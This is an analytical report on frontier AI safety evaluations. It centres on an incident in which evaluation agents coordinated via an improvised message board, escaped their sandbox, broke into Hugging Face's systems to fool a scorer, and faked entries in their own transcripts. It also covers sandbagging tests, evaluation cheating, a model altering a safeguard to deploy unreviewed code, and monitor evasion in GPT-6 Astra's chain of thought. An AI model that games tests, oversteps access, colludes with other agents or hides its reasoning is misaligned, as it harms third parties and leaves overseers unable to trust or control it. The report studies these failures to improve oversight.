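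In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so no model could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off an alert, and AISI reported no damage. OpenAI had a more serious breach during its testing in 2026, which affected the AI company Hugging Face.

The models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results. Reading transcripts takes time that evaluators don't always have before a release. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

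Even when evaluators detect the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Counting those runs as failures may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with a skill it may not have. At GPT-5.4's rate, this choice could move a success rate by up to 14 percentage points. The cautious choice for an inability argument is to report both figures, as OpenAI does with refusals. Making cheating harder is better still. OpenAI ran another of its cyber tests, ExploitGym, without internet access, and had an AI judge confirm that Astra used the flaw the task was about.

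### Models that underperform on purpose

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means deliberately holding back on an evaluation. They recommended guarding against it by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task done well. This training would make it hard for a model to keep holding back, but it isn't a guarantee, because the examples may be poor or may not suit the way the model works.

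To test whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told its models to underperform deliberately. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their scores from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A second AI model monitored their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11 percent of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which sees everything a model does and not just its reasoning, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions.

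Astra did this on instruction, so the test is evidence of ability, not of a tendency. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide the sandbagging, it didn't try to hide it. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. A 16-point drop would have been enough to take Astra's adjusted score on the tacit knowledge test below the threshold. Models that can recognise a test could also perform poorly only on tests.

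### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. Users of these open-weight models can switch off any classifier and train away the refusals. Arguments about safeguards are then of little use, and the developer relies heavily on arguing that the model can't do enough harm. That argument also has to cover modified versions of the model, and it has to remain valid over time because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

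OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges as an agent. The company never released these versions.

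According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train the larger model to the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Even the maliciously trained versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model below High in both areas. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached High, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

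This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary evaluation, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. It also reduces the worry about refusals and sandbagging, since the training rewarded the model for succeeding. But some attackers may have better data, and Goemans and colleagues give the example of a government with a private collection of software flaws. The tests also reflect the methods available in August 2025, and anyone can still download the model and apply newer ones. The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as any baseline set by competitors.

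Open models have been catching up since then. In July 2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, and the gap stays about the same, defenders will have less than a year between the first closed model that can break into a network like The Last Ones and an open model that anybody can use to do the same. Cost won't stop many people either, since a full run on an AISI range cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

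A developer can also try to make an open model less capable by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective in open protein models, but that the effect might not last once someone fine-tunes the model. An inability argument for a filtered model would therefore need the model's scores after fine-tuning, like those OpenAI measured for gpt-oss.

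## When the evaluation itself goes wrong: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack, so a model that escapes the test can do real damage. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Without being asked to, models working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report that August, OpenAI called the incident the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

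Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few of the agents ran on Sol itself.

### Two months of warnings

The incident began in training on May 8, when an agent without internet access got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages, and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the same service asking for it. Other agents found these notes and added their own. By May 26 they had an improvised message board and a way onto the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both.

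On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the service late on July 4. While investigating the outage, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of the service. The responders took it offline, blocked the weakness they knew about, and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

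By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. On July 10 one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

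Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It connected the two incidents on July 20 and disclosed this publicly the next day. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It shut down the research model, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it also paused some other work and delayed GPT-6 Astra.

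OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The June 27 decision looks bad in hindsight because it came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. But the July attack came from new runs, so stopping the June run might not have prevented it. The restart on July 7 was arguably the bigger mistake. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over an internal service, and it fixed the particular weakness they had used. The leaders handling the incident hadn't realized that the agents were working together, although other staff had seen the message board in May and June.

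### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what the agents wrote and did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

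OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) said the models attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn more about the scorer, hoping to fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without doing it. However, they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

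The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have considered this cheating. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent's written reasoning describes the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then continues, "Yet goal solution." Another agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. A third then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers.

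This is a problem for anyone who estimates risk from the failure rate of single runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority ever used the board. But the runs were not separate, so a rare failure could spread in a way that testing one agent at a time would have missed. One agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help, and within three hours more than 50 agents were using the board. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for some hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined it.

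The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious experiments. The faked entries were aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people. But evaluators rely on transcripts to tell whether a model cheated, so even a crude ability to alter them is worrying. The investigators' figures are also somewhat uncertain, because they had only six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

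### Why they did it

OpenAI blames a combination of reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals.

The best evidence comes from the impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken in the way the task requires. The share of unsolved tasks may be lower than that because OpenAI's scorer accepted a right answer however the model had obtained it.

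Impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for another way to succeed, but not why they were willing to attack a company. To find out why, OpenAI reviewed its training records. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, for which it was also rewarded.

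A model rewarded in this way learns to respond to a blocked route by looking for a hole in the system. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's own review of past runs, using monitors it had improved after the incident. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared, and the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover training.

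The unauthorised communication has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they began sharing work in situations where they were supposed to work alone as a result. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the training run, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

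Agents that were allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Good elicitation requires this, but it also gives a model more time to look for a way out.

### Testing with the safeguards off

The agents on ExploitGym ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products or the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut that rate more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked.

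These results are more reassuring about OpenAI's customers than about its next evaluation. In a capability evaluation, testers remove the protections that would normally restrain a very able model and instruct it to attack something. If the isolation fails, little else prevents the model from reaching other people's computers. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

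Testers have to turn off the safeguards that block hacking to measure how well a model can hack. But isolating the machines, monitoring the agents and having a quick way to stop a run don't lower the score of a model that is doing its task honestly, so OpenAI could have made all three much stronger in July without distorting the results. It has since put high-risk work in stricter isolation, with two separate layers of network controls, and fully removed the package service from the environment where the agents had used it. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training runs and evaluations. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

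### From findings to fixes

Better isolation limits what a misbehaving model can reach. OpenAI also wanted to make its models less likely to misbehave, and to make its staff respond sooner when they do. Its findings correspond roughly to these changes:

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Agents saw that the attack was out of scope and went ahead | More material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties in pretraining, the first stage of training |
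| Training rewarded cheating and probing | Reward models, which score behaviour during reinforcement learning, now also look for unsafe conduct |
| Probing and serious unauthorised communication grew during a training run | Thresholds for containing a problem at once, correcting it during training, or correcting it before the next run |
| Agents took goals from one another | Training and tests on messages that arrive through unverified channels |
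| A model not meant for release did most of the damage | Alignment evaluations for internal and experimental models too |
| Staff saw warnings but didn't stop the runs or pass on their significance | Set triggers for escalation, round-the-clock alerts, and clear rules on who can stop a run |

The most concrete change is to incident response. On June 27, staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, a severe alert pages people at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The planned triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the responders saw in June.

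The intervention thresholds are harder to assess because OpenAI hasn't said how much probing would trigger each response. They would have been useful here, since the probing was already growing during training. The new reward models also have to recognise the behaviour, and OpenAI admits that it is difficult to draw a line between this behaviour and the clever shortcuts users often want.

None of the measures listed in OpenAI's plan removes impossible tasks from training and evaluations, although the company found that these tasks caused much of the behaviour. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't catch them all at this scale. It also plans to train models to be more honest about their failures, which might make them more likely to report that a task can't be done.

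### Did the training fixes generalise?

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in several situations that resemble parts of the incident. For the planted-shortcut test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure. Getting this copy was outside the assignment and required about as much hacking as one of the easier ExploitGym tasks. A well-behaved model should leave the copy alone no matter how often it fails at the real task.

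Another test, Respecting Warnings, begins just after a model doing office work has run into a restriction, such as an access-denied message. The model fails if it looks for a way around the restriction. The table gives results from the OpenAI system card, at the highest reasoning effort where the card specifies one.

| Behaviour | When OpenAI built the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
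| Attacked the planted shortcut | After the incident | 55.4% | 0% |
| Kept looking for a way around a warning | After Astra's training | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a reviewer that had blocked an action | After Astra's training | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | After the incident | 52% | 0% |

Like held-out attackers, tests built after training are stronger evidence because they can't have influenced the model. Developers can keep adjusting a model until it scores well on an existing test, perhaps without intending to. Later tests don't fully solve this problem, since the developer still chooses what to test and may have trained against the same general kind of failure.

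By this standard, the fall from 64 to 19 percent on the warnings test is better evidence of generalisation than the fall from 55.4 percent to zero on the planted-shortcut test. OpenAI says only that it built the planted-shortcut test after the incident, and by then it knew which failure it wanted to prevent. It did not create training tasks with planted shortcuts, but Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The warnings test is less like the incident. Most of Astra's remaining failures on it were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran it without the outer controls that would probably have stopped many of them.

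Astra's zero on the planted shortcut doesn't seem to come from lack of skill. When OpenAI reran a slightly updated version in September, Sol attacked in 59.6 percent of cases and succeeded in 53.0 percent, so nearly nine in ten of its attacks worked. Astra, the better hacker, again made no attempt and solved the real task in 1.3 percent of cases. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48 percent for Sol, so its rate evidently depends on the version or settings of the test. The gap between the models is large whichever figure is used.

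OpenAI's system card says the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in the real world, because the test covers two planted services during unusually hard hacking challenges. The rule of three could put an upper limit on the failure rate in that setting, but not in others.

An AISI test reported in the same card shows why the warning is needed. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, much like the conditions at OpenAI in July. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to get the code accepted. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in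 2 of 500 runs. Astra therefore mostly obeys explicit boundaries but is much less reliable when it has to infer them. Its obedience to explicit rules is still an improvement on July, when the agents ignored explicit instructions to use only the intended method.

Astra may also behave differently because it suspects a test. In the AISI runs, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 12 percent figure overstates the danger. In other tests, suspicion could make it behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation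 weren't substantial evidence either way.

A critic on LessWrong thinks OpenAI has mostly patched the failures it knew about. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra does only two or three times better than Sol in realistic workplace tests, and calls the results consistent with a "whack-a-mole approach" that leaves the underlying problem in place. The figures partly support this. With the instructions that users get by default, Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.0 percent of the deliberately difficult workplace tasks, compared with 8.0 percent for Sol. Without those instructions, though, the rates were 3.4 and 18.8 percent, a more than fivefold difference.

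OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation. Astra took 34 actions that OpenAI's monitor classified as seriously misaligned, and Sol took 73. In one case Astra changed a safeguard that had blocked it from deploying unreviewed code, then tried to deploy the code. Minor misbehaviour fell from 19.46 percent of tasks with Sol to 13.62 percent with Astra, so the critic is wrong to say that it was almost equally common in both models. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, however, and agents first got into Hugging Face using credentials they had found.

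Narrow patching would produce this pattern, but so would broader training that works best on blatant violations. Breaking into the test's own infrastructure is more clearly wrong than using a password that happens to be within reach during a debugging job. Patching alone is a poor explanation for the improvement on tests that didn't exist during training. It is also unclear how much of that improvement came from the response to the incident, because OpenAI says many of the methods were in development well before July.

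The results for the other GPT-6 models are uneven too. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, also did not use the planted shortcut, but it improved only modestly on the warnings test. When it found a message board with improper instructions, it followed them 11 percent of the time.

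## Releasing a model rated Critical: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was still rebuilding its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in when tests showed that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be much better at hacking. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. It stopped any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

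On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned run was still on hold on that date. The runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, and it restarted a large one on August 28.

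OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it believed the safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

### What the framework requires at Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

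A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI wrote that rule in April 2025, when it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it built one. The framework's examples of safeguards stop at High. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way, but at launch OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition. Its public summary of Astra's safeguards contains no Critical standard. OpenAI may have set one in its internal Safeguards Report, parts of which it keeps private because they could help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI met its own condition for continuing development, though they can see that it paused the work that fell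 short of its new controls and continued the rest.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse a decision.

For a release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't set a numerical threshold. In his April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the framework's sections on safeguards barely specify how sure OpenAI has to be, so it "isn't much of a commitment". That objection matters more at Critical, because OpenAI has to rely on its safeguards with a more dangerous model.

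### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The most direct evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents, and the experts could supervise for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

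The Critical rating was a cautious judgement. Two targets aren't "many", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, including some against browsers, phones and cloud databases, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI's cyber range results in December suggested that the rating was right.

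### The case for release

OpenAI had two kinds of harm to prevent. A malicious user could employ Astra in an attack, or Astra could attack something without being asked to, as the agents had in July. The company's public case comes down to five claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only vetted users can use the advanced hacking functions | The standard version completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, and the vetted-access version 92% | Measurement, plus a judgement that vetted users are trustworthy |
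| Astra is hard to jailbreak | It refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, against 59.0% for Sol | Measurement and comparison |
| Astra mostly stays within its permissions | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for Sol | Comparison |
| Isolation and monitoring would contain a misbehaving model | New controls, and tests of the monitors | Some measurement, mostly judgement |
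| A staged rollout limits the damage from surprises | Vetted organisations got access first | Judgement |

The restriction on hacking functions is the best measured of these. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, has a setting called Daybreak Blue that lets Astra do much more security work. With this setting, Astra completed 76.9 percent of requests for authorised attack exercises, compared with 7.4 percent without it. It still fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced hacking requests.

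The figures cover ordinary requests and don't measure what someone could do with a jailbreak or a hijacked account. OpenAI lists hijacked accounts as a threat in its system card and requires stronger account security for individual Daybreak users. The framework suggests having red teamers try to create accounts without detection, but the card gives no result for such a test.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own defences.

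OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or roughly 23 years. But OpenAI doesn't report how many new jailbreaks its searches found or how much effort each one took, and an estimate like the one in AISI's example safety case would require both figures.

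OpenAI also reports that the model that makes the final decision to block dangerous answers performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. That might have been good enough for a model rated High, but Astra is much better at hacking and has about the same level of protection at this step.

The evidence on behaviour includes the follow-up tests to the Hugging Face incident and a test by Apollo Research. In Apollo's simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra still repeated some of its false claims when a human asked follow-up questions. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, though its tests covered only a narrow set of bad behaviours.

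To isolate Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, tightened access to them, and required models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. It also tested Astra on 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that help contain OpenAI's internal agents. Astra broke 10, while Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components alone because they are surrounded by further layers. This is how defence in depth should work, but the result also shows that a layer can quickly stop being useful.

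When Astra is used outside OpenAI, a monitor now examines its reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can pause or end a conversation. In August OpenAI said its internal monitoring system used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored. The external monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's APIs, and for some requests through another it can send an alert but can't automatically stop the agent. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, harm can happen before it intervenes.

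The staged rollout was very short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". A few days might expose an obvious fault, but they are unlikely to reveal a jailbreak that takes weeks to find or a failure that occurs once in many thousands of long tasks. The slower rollout of advanced cyber access is a more useful precaution.

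### Is safer than Sol safe enough?

Many of OpenAI's figures compare Astra with Sol. These comparisons are good evidence that the new training worked, but much weaker evidence that Astra is safe enough to release, because Astra can do more damage when it fails.

Expected harm per task is roughly the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the average damage from one. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's rate of serious flags was a little under half of Sol's. Astra's expected harm per task is therefore higher if its serious failures do more than about 2.1 times as much damage as Sol's (73 divided by 34). Nobody has measured how the damage compares, but a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems could plausibly pass that threshold. More people using the model for longer tasks would raise total harm further.

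Sol isn't a very demanding standard either. It was rated High, and a few of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on it, although with production safeguards off. OpenAI does claim, as its framework requires, that the remaining risk is low enough in absolute terms. The internal Safeguards Report is supposed to include an assessment of that risk, but the public summary gives neither an estimate nor the level OpenAI would have considered too high.

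### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

The strongest evidence against the argument for release is in OpenAI's own system card. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals when the model misbehaves. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Monitors check it for signs of misbehavior because it can reveal intentions that the model's actions alone don't.

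AISI measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder. The first is solving problems without writing down any reasoning. On competition mathematics, Astra had a 50 percent chance of solving problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty this way, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The second is controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Astra followed instructions about this in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol, but its control weakens over longer stretches of reasoning.

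AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall. AISI also ran out of time for the tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent. Those tests were the most relevant, since OpenAI is worried about what agents do over long tasks.

Most of OpenAI's worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, as the company stresses. In one test, however, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, made that monitor less likely to catch it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every case. OpenAI uses this fuller kind of monitoring in its products, and it should work well against blatant attacks. It is less reliable when a harmful action, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, looks like an honest mistake.

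OpenAI's second defence is that it found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the danger is mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. But AISI's results suggest that this set of tasks has grown a lot in one model generation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also disputes the finding about hidden reasoning, and argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment could be a warning sign.

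OpenAI's main answer is that alignment matters more than monitoring. It writes that it is "confident in still deploying this model" because of Astra's greater respect for restrictions. But some of the evidence for that respect also comes from reading chains of thought. OpenAI's monitor judged the simulated coding tasks partly by the models' written reasoning, so serious flags may have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Tests that check only what a model did, like the one with the planted shortcut, don't have this problem.

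Monitoring also protects against errors in the alignment tests. If OpenAI relies on those tests to justify weaker monitoring, the two safeguards are less independent than they look. Its framework accounts for this by requiring the argument for the safeguards to still hold when a High or Critical model is found to be both able and inclined to undermine them. OpenAI's tests showed more ability than inclination, so it is debatable whether the rule applied.

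Transformer, which covers AI policy, called the combination "a recipe for a model that is very hard to monitor or control". It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. Williams's worry isn't proof, and AISI's sabotage test found no such behaviour. But OpenAI's sandbagging tests suggest that the company would struggle to confirm or rule this out by watching Astra work.

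OpenAI concedes that another few generations like this could make it much less confident in its current monitoring. It is trying to reverse the change and to develop monitors that examine a model's internal activity. It hasn't found the cause, but says it is fairly confident that it didn't create the problem by directly rewarding particular kinds of reasoning.

### How long outside testers had

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had fast access and could see the model's reasoning. Three days is short even by industry standards. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that developers and testers had published by April 2026. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of its results by hand. The table shows some of the published times, with Astra's added.

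| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
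| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of these tests took that long. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest, with access four weeks before release and three weeks of work. OpenAI's process for Astra, from the first public warning to the launch, took a day less than four weeks.

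The table doesn't show that testing times are shrinking, because the testers had different jobs and many developers never disclose how long they allowed. It does help explain why some testers won't draw firm conclusions, as when Apollo declined to do so about Astra. Apollo had earlier given no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

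OpenAI's jailbreak testers, four private firms, were in a better position because they had worked on earlier launches and already knew the company's policies and safeguards. They could also see which layer had blocked an attempt. Such experience can make up for some lost time, but it helps less when a new model behaves differently from earlier ones.

In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the August delay a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but he said how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment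 is to verify. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

### Changes after launch

OpenAI corrected and expanded the system card several times in September, most importantly on September 9, six days after launch. In *Safety overview* (2026), its launch-day summary, OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than Sol without mentioning in that passage that Astra might recognise tests. The revised card adds that limitation to its summary. It also identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and warns that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

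In the same update, OpenAI changed how it reports on models that think about how someone will grade or monitor them. It removed a chart comparing models, which it said caused confusion, and clarified that it counts only the thoughts a model writes down. This is a serious limitation for a model that can do more without writing anything.

On September 22 OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions, which it had run with the wrong settings. The correction did not affect the Critical rating. OpenAI also published results from slightly updated alignment tests. Astra again made no attempt to get around a reviewer that had blocked it, while Sol's failure rate was 7.3 percent, up from 5 percent in the original tests.

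A week later OpenAI added an appendix about dots, a new product consisting of always-on agents that run on Astra. The framework calls for a new assessment when the way people use a model changes significantly and the old reports no longer fit. Always-on agents have more opportunities to misbehave while nobody is watching, and they depend more on monitoring, which OpenAI had just reported was getting harder.

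## Safety cases before training continues: OpenAI's 2026 guidelines

OpenAI wrote Astra's system card to support a release decision. But most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so even a careful release decision couldn't have prevented the attack.

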